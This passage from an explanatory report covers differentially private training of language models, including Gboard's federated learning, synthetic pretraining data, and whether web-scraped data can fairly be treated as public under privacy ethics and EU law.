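A company that fine-tunes VaultGemma privately, so that both stages of training are private, may therefore end up with a model that can hardly do the task. Better settings would probably help, since Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 and a low learning rate, the kind of settings that Li, Tramèr and colleagues had found unsuitable for private fine-tuning.

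The absence of leaks is also more than the guarantee ensures. For a secret that appears in 50 examples, ε = 5 per example becomes ε = 250, which is too large to rule out a leak. The noise seems to have prevented leaks partly by keeping the private models from learning much at all. Better-tuned private training would improve accuracy, but it might also make frequent secrets easier to extract.

### How Gboard trains on what people type

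Private training has been most successful in products with small models and millions of users. Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses small language models to suggest the next word and correct typing errors. Text on web pages differs too much from what people type to their friends, so Google wants to train these models on what users type.

Gboard uses federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without sending their text to Google. In each round, the server sends the current model to several thousand phones, which train it briefly on their own text and return only the changes in its weights. For privacy, the training system clips each phone's change and adds noise to the sum, as DP-SGD does with gradients. The privacy unit is therefore a whole user, which is much stronger than VaultGemma's unit of a single sequence.

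For this setting, Google uses a family of algorithms called DP-FTRL. The standard DP-SGD accounting assumes that the server can draw phones at random, but in practice a phone can take part only when it is charging and on Wi-Fi. DP-FTRL needs no random draws, and its accounting depends on how many rounds a phone joins and how far apart those rounds are. The algorithms correlate the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise.

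Google pretrains the model on C4, a public collection of web text, before the private rounds, so those rounds can use the privacy budget to learn what is specific to typing. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes this as the first use of pretraining for a private model trained directly on users' data.

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, February 2024) reported the privacy guarantees for more than 30 Gboard models in at least seven languages. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69. In A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, these models did clearly better than older non-neural models or about as well as earlier language models trained without DP. The performance lost to DP in the product was therefore small, at least by the measures Google used.

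Population size strongly affected these guarantees. For Portuguese in Brazil, Google could use more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds and let each phone join at most twice, which gave ε = 0.994. The first Spanish model for Spain, which has a smaller population, had ε = 8.9 in 2022. Google later reduced this to 5.37, and then to 3.42 by changing only the algorithm. Each figure covers one trained model, so a user whose phone helps train several models has a larger total ε under the composition rule.

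### Synthetic text for pretraining

Web text differs from phone messages in both style and topic. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, tried to close this gap without looking at anyone's messages. They used PaLM 2-S, one of Google's large language models, in three ways:

- to select the 17% of C4 whose topics people might discuss on their phones
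- to rewrite some of the selected articles as chats
- to invent chats between people of various ages, on various occasions and topics

The invented chats alone were too uniform, containing only 79% of the 30,000 words in the keyboard model's vocabulary, compared with 99% for the rewritten articles. A mixture of all three kinds of text worked best. A model with about six million weights pretrained on this mixture predicted the next word on users' phones more accurately than one pretrained on plain C4, by 22.8% in the United States and 19.0% in India. These gains are relative, so an accuracy of 10% would rise to about 12%.

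Most of this head start disappeared after private training on real typing. The new model's accuracy was then better than or comparable to that of the model pretrained on C4, and it also did better in an A/B test. A later paper, *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), reports that pretraining on the synthetic text consistently led to faster private training and slightly higher accuracy afterwards. It also reports that private training on users' data still improves the models significantly and remains critical for launching them. The sensitive data clearly add something here that public data could not supply, which many of the benchmarks in earlier sections failed to show.

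By July 2025, every production Gboard language model trained on user data had a DP guarantee. The small private models now also help to improve larger models that are hard to train on phones. For example, Gboard's proofreading feature needs pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, which Google's Gemini model creates by inserting typical errors into synthetic messages. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes how Google then gives more weight to the pairs that seem most useful for real typing. Google estimates usefulness from the scores of a small, privately trained keyboard model and a few A/B test results.

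The large model thus learns about users indirectly. Using the small model's scores is post-processing, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss from training that model. Google has used a related idea to generate differentially private synthetic data for purposes such as classifying safe content, according to Google Research's *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*.

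### A guarantee that outsiders can check

Until recently, Gboard's users had to trust Google to add the noise, since they could not see which programs ran on its servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that lets outsiders inspect this step. Phones encrypt training text and upload it, and only a trusted execution environment can decrypt it. This is a protected part of a server that can prove to others which program it is running. Before uploading, the phone checks that Google has published the permitted programs in a public log. Outside experts can read these programs and check how they add noise.

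The new system also improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, because all the data are available before training starts. In the old system, phones that were often charging took part repeatedly, while others never did. A Japanese model trained under the old system for 38 days used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new system collected uploads from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of them.

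With more phones, each needs to take part less often, and the program can space its rounds evenly. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of times a phone took part fell from eight to three, and the noise multiplier needed for the same guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

Daly and colleagues then compared a new English model with the one in production, using groups of 3.5 million phones. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same, while the privacy budget, measured in ρ (the alternative measure from the first section), fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Daly and colleagues call this a threefold reduction, but ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ, so it fell by a smaller factor, from about 8.3 to 4.7 by the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

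The new design sends users' text off the phone in encrypted form, and the text's safety depends on protected hardware that has known weaknesses. So far Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million weights, a hundredth the size of VaultGemma. Larger models would probably need protected graphics processors and faster links between the machines.

### Apple's private polls

Apple has also trained models on users' phones. Daly and colleagues mention its federated system for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard. For some newer writing features, Apple combines synthetic text with a private poll, much as Private Evolution uses private images to choose among synthetic ones.

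A language model first writes many synthetic emails on everyday topics. Apple sends numerical summaries of them to phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone finds the summary closest to a few of its recent emails and randomises its answer before sending it. Apple can estimate from many such answers which synthetic emails are most typical, and use those to test or improve its models, without reliably learning which summary any one phone chose.

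Each phone adds its own noise, so users do not have to trust the server to add it, as they did in Gboard's earlier system. But the total noise is much larger for the same ε, so this kind of poll can detect only patterns that very many people share.

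## Whether data on the web can be treated as public

Gboard's privacy guarantee covers the people who type on their phones but not the people whose words are in C4, the web text on which Google pretrained the keyboard model. Most of the gains from public data in the earlier sections come with a similar exception for the people whose data was treated as public. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this exception is too serious for developers to call such models private.

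### The argument

Their reasoning has four premises:

1. People put some personal data online for one particular purpose, and other data about them reaches the web without their knowledge.
2. A model that trains on such data without DP may memorise it and pass it on to people who would never have found the original.
3. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so the finished model can still leak what it memorised in pretraining.
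4. People who hear that a model is "privacy-preserving" expect it not to reveal their data, wherever the developer got it.

If these arguments are right, calling such a model private misleads people. When the model leaks something, they may also lose trust in uses of differential privacy that cover all the data, such as the US census.

The main example is Peter W., whose contact details Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², a much stricter privacy budget than in almost any experiment described so far. When Peter starts typing a sentence about his phone number, the model completes the number and adds his fax number, postal address and email address. The company tells him it has kept its privacy promise, because he published the number himself years earlier, alongside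 technical documents in a report to the government. The company is invented, but Peter is real and GPT-2 has memorized his number.

The company's answer is correct. GPT-2 had learned the number before private training began, and the guarantee covers only the chat messages.

Peter chose to publish his number, but people's data can also end up on the web without their intending it. GPT-2 also trained on a transcript of several thousand chat messages in which a group discussed sensitive political topics, probably without knowing they were being recorded. In another reported case, a programmer accidentally uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the coding assistant Copilot memorised it, and another user withdrew money with it.

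### Privacy as a matter of context

The first premise draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not on whether the information is secret. A reader with a question about Peter's report can properly have his number, but a chatbot that gives it to a stranger breaks those norms.

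*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) connects this theory with the legal idea of practical obscurity. Facts that are scattered across the web or hard to find have some protection in practice, and gathering them in one place removes that protection. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point with doxing, the malicious release of someone's personal details in an easily accessible form. Doxing does harm even if each detail was already available somewhere. They conclude that whoever trains the model shares responsibility with whoever first published the data, which they describe as a subjective moral argument that leaves legal liability aside.

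The strength of the argument depends on how much a model adds to existing ways of finding the data. If an ordinary web search returns Peter's number, a model that repeats it adds little. A model can add much more by connecting anonymous posts with a name, or by finding every photograph of one person.

### Three replies

One defence of the usual practice is that the guarantee is true as long as the developer states its scope. Tramèr and colleagues agree that the guarantee is rigorous and precise, but they object to calling the whole model "private". A better description would meet their objection, for example "fine-tuned on our users' messages with differential privacy; the pretraining data have no such protection". Changing the description doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it corrects only the false impression, and the model will still output Peter's number.

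Another reply is that the pretrained model exists anyway. Anyone can download GPT-2 and extract the number, so a company that fine-tunes the model with DP exposes nothing new about Peter and protects its own users. This reply seems right if the only alternative is to fine-tune the same model without DP, because that would not help Peter.

The reply is weaker when the pretrained weights are not public, as with the networks Google pretrained on its internal JFT images. A product built on such a network gives outsiders a new way to reach the data. Even with an open model, the product may reach many people who would never download the weights. Fine-tuning can also make pretraining data easier to extract. Hong and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning increased the leakage of memorised training images from image generators, but this doesn't show that DP-SGD has the same effect.

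A third reply is that the developer can explain all this to users. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that this would work, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy when it covers all the data. With public pretraining, they would also have to understand that there are two classes of data, and they may not know which of their own data are in each. A more basic problem is that the company can inform its users but usually has no way to reach people in the web data who, unlike Peter, are not also users.

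These replies address the complaint about misleading labels better than the one about exposure. How serious the exposure is depends partly on how much personal data the web datasets contain.

### What an audit of a web dataset found

Hong and colleagues examined DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images for training models like CLIP. Its curators gathered the image links from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. CommonPool overlaps substantially with its predecessor, LAION-5B, parts of which were used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen. Tramèr and colleagues list LAION-5B among the datasets that studies of private learning have used as public data.

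The audit covered a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million images. Software read the text in the images, then flagged images and captions that might contain personal data. The researchers checked the matches by hand because the software made many mistakes. For instance, it flagged government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions, but it tended to mistake random strings of characters for such numbers.

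They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. They also estimated how many images show the résumé or cover letter of a real person:

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of the text in the images | 3,770 |
| Image still available for download | 3,634 |
| Legible document, not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matches an online profile or news article on at least three details | 168 |

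The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so scaling up the 168 matches gives an estimate of about 168,000 such images, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. This is probably an underestimate, because the keyword search missed some résumés and some real applicants have no public profile. A few documents disclosed a disability, the result of a background check, or the birth dates of the applicant's dependants. Twenty of the 168 appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so taking down the original would not have removed every copy.

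The curators had tried to protect people by blurring faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed faces in at least 100 million images. Anyone who downloads the dataset can also turn the blurring off, and the dataset includes a list of face positions that makes the faces easy to find.

The context had often changed too. One caption names a high-school student who attended an LGBTQ event. The student had given an interview and supplied the photograph for a news article, which is not the same as agreeing to its use in training a model. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked, about a fifth of them because the server refused access. Someone may therefore have restricted access to roughly 4% of the images, which older copies of the dataset still contain.

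The audit supports the first premise on a large scale. It does not test the second, since, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, a model will not necessarily reproduce everything in its training data. The experiments in the first section suggest that verbatim leaks of randomly chosen passages are rare, but web datasets are so large that rare leaks can still affect many people. If a model reproduced one in a thousand of the résumés estimated to be in the dataset, it would expose at least 136 applicants.

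### Chest X-rays with two labels

In private learning research, whether a dataset counts as public often depends on its role in the experiment. The studies in the earlier sections use three chest X-ray datasets as follows.

| Collection | Treated as sensitive by | Treated as public by |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Mokhtari and colleagues; Berrada and colleagues; Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | Chen, Afonja and colleagues |
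| MIMIC-CXR | Berrada and colleagues | Chen, Afonja and colleagues; Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, in one of two versions |
| ChestX-ray14 | Gu and colleagues; Chen, Afonja and colleagues | Gu and colleagues, for a part of it |

Chen, Afonja and colleagues, who introduced DP-MixMin, define public data as data that developers can treat as non-sensitive. Their introduction cites MIMIC-CXR as an example of sensitive medical records, but their experiments use it as public data.

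This is defensible in an experiment, since some dataset has to stand in for the public data and researchers already have access to these. But a hospital that copied the procedure would release a model with no privacy guarantee for any of the roughly 65,000 patients in CheXpert. Others, not the patients, released the scans for research, and a commercial product is a different context. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues show that a developer can instead pretrain on such scans with DP, which lowers AUC by about five points under private fine-tuning.

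In an interview for AIhub's *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining* (2024), Kamath suggests that developers stop sorting all data into "public" and "private". They could instead record how each source came to be online, whether the people in it agreed to its use in training, and what was removed from it. For the X-rays, they would state that the pretraining data includes patients and that the privacy guarantee does not cover them.

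### What the law requires

Whether accessible data are free to use depends on the jurisdiction. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, and Hong and colleagues point out that it makes no general exception for data that are already public. Some US state laws do, including California's, which excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. A phone number that someone has posted openly might therefore not count as personal information in California, while the GDPR would protect it.

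#### When a model counts as anonymous

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, set out a test for anonymity in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain the data through queries, is insignificant for everyone whose data was used in training. Authorities decide case by case and must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. They may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

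The EDPB tells authorities to look for differential privacy, among other techniques, but no single technique is conclusive. The EDPB's test also covers the pretraining data. If a company privately fine-tunes a web-pretrained model, its ε is evidence only about the people in the fine-tuning data, not about people like Peter. The company would need other evidence for them, such as extraction tests, and the EDPB warns that passing such a test is evidence only against the kinds of attack it covers.

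The opinion also implies that using an existing public model does not relieve a company of all responsibility for how the developer trained it. If the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it should make an appropriate check that the developer did not process the data unlawfully. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks.

#### Changes in 2026

Developers who scrape the web usually rely on a legal ground called legitimate interest, which does not require consent. They must have a lawful interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on how to meet these conditions. The EDPB recommends that developers avoid sites that clearly oppose scraping, filter out certain kinds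 of data, and reduce the risk that models memorise and repeat what they collect. Pretraining with DP would be one way to reduce that risk. Public consultation on the draft ended on 30 October.

Weighing the interests involves considering what people can reasonably expect, which brings the law close to contextual integrity. *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, by the law firm Reed Smith, includes login walls and robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator states what automated programs may collect, among the relevant signs of these expectations. Old datasets may not reflect such signs. CommonPool's links come from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022, and Hong and colleagues report that many sites began to restrict scraping for AI only after that.

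The GDPR may also change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also add an article stating explicitly that developers may process personal data for AI on the ground of legitimate interest.

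Commentators disagree about how much this would change. The German news site KIberblick, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), writes that developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would in effect presume that the developer's interest prevails. KIberblick describes a narrower rule for sensitive categories such as health data, which could be in a training set only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was not technically possible, keep them out of the model's outputs. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament may not settle its position until February 2027, and negotiations come after that.

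Even if the article became law, it would not extend the DP guarantee to anyone in the pretraining data. It would make some training easier to justify legally, but it would have no bearing on whether the resulting model should be called private.

### Openly licensed and consented data

Developers could avoid part of the problem by choosing their pretraining data more carefully. For example, they could use the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text on which Chen, Afonja and colleagues pretrained their model for the Enron emails.

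An open licence settles the copyright question of whether the developer may copy a text. Hong and colleagues distinguish the owner of a work from the person it is about, and privacy concerns the person it is about. A photographer can license a portrait without asking the person in it, and an author can license an article that discusses a neighbour's illness. A licence can also cover only part of a dataset. CommonPool's permissive licence applies to the table of links and captions, not to the images.

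Licensed text may still be safer in practice. Tramèr and colleagues mention Wikipedia as a highly curated source that may carry a low risk of containing sensitive information. An openly licensed corpus could leave out much of what the CommonPool audit found, such as scanned passports on image-hosting sites. But that depends on which sources its curators choose and how they check them, so a developer would need to audit the corpus for privacy as well as check its licences.

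Consent addresses privacy more directly, but only if people understand what they are agreeing to. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an app that asks users to share data to help improve the product. Those users may expect the developer to see their data but not realise that a model could reveal it to every other user. One person's consent also does not cover the other people who appear in their messages and photographs. Because developers have to ask each person, consented datasets will probably remain far smaller than web collections. They are therefore better suited to methods that need few public examples, such as those that shape the steps of private training, than to large-scale pretraining.

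Nobody knows how much accuracy a developer would lose by using only carefully chosen data. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the value of pretraining seemed to come mostly from massive, uncurated datasets, and they left open whether curated datasets could match them. The Common Pile experiment does not settle this because it compared different mixtures of the same corpus and included no model pretrained on web text. A direct test would pretrain one copy of a network on licensed text and another on the same amount of web text, then fine-tune both privately on the same sensitive data.

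The answer may depend on the model's size. In the experiments on selective pretraining, only the larger models benefited from the whole web corpus, so a smaller licensed corpus might work well for a small model, such as one for a keyboard.

Developers can also remove personal data from an ordinary web corpus, but automatic filters can be unreliable, as the faces missed in CommonPool show. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that removing some personal information can lead a model to memorise what is left. Developers can instead apply DP to pretraining, as Google did with VaultGemma, but this greatly reduces accuracy and gives weaker protection to text that recurs.

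### Sending data to a remote service

Even if the pretraining data were harmless, the objection would remain that very large models run on a company's server, so users must send the company their messages or medical images.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a developer who can reach the accuracy a product needs in two ways. One is to fine-tune a large pretrained model with differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data, but the model is too large to run on users' devices, so they have to send their data to a server. The other is to fine-tune a small model without differential privacy. Users can run it on their own devices and keep their data there, but it may memorise the training data. The large model is also harder to train on people's devices, so the owners of the training data may have to upload their data too.

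When they wrote, the models in studies of private fine-tuning were roughly 100 to 10,000 times as large as MobileBERT, a language model with about 25 million weights that was designed for phones. Cryptographic methods that let a server compute on data it cannot read were several orders of magnitude too slow for the larger models.

Small models have since improved a great deal, and Tramèr and colleagues added a note about this to their paper. Developers now release capable language models with one to three billion weights, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. At two bytes per weight, these two need about 2.5 and 5 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops and some newer phones can provide.

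The objection was never very strong for many image tasks. Berrada and colleagues' chest X-ray network, which had a small privacy gap, takes up only about 0.3 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so a hospital could run it on an ordinary computer.

For language, the trade-off remains on harder tasks. The small models that Noor and colleagues fine-tuned privately lost a great deal of accuracy on MNLI, although better training settings would probably narrow the gap. A developer who still needed a much larger model for acceptable accuracy would face the choice that Tramèr and colleagues describe. Protected hardware on the server could ease that choice by hiding users' data from the company. Google already uses such hardware to train Gboard's models, but so far only those with up to 10 million weights.
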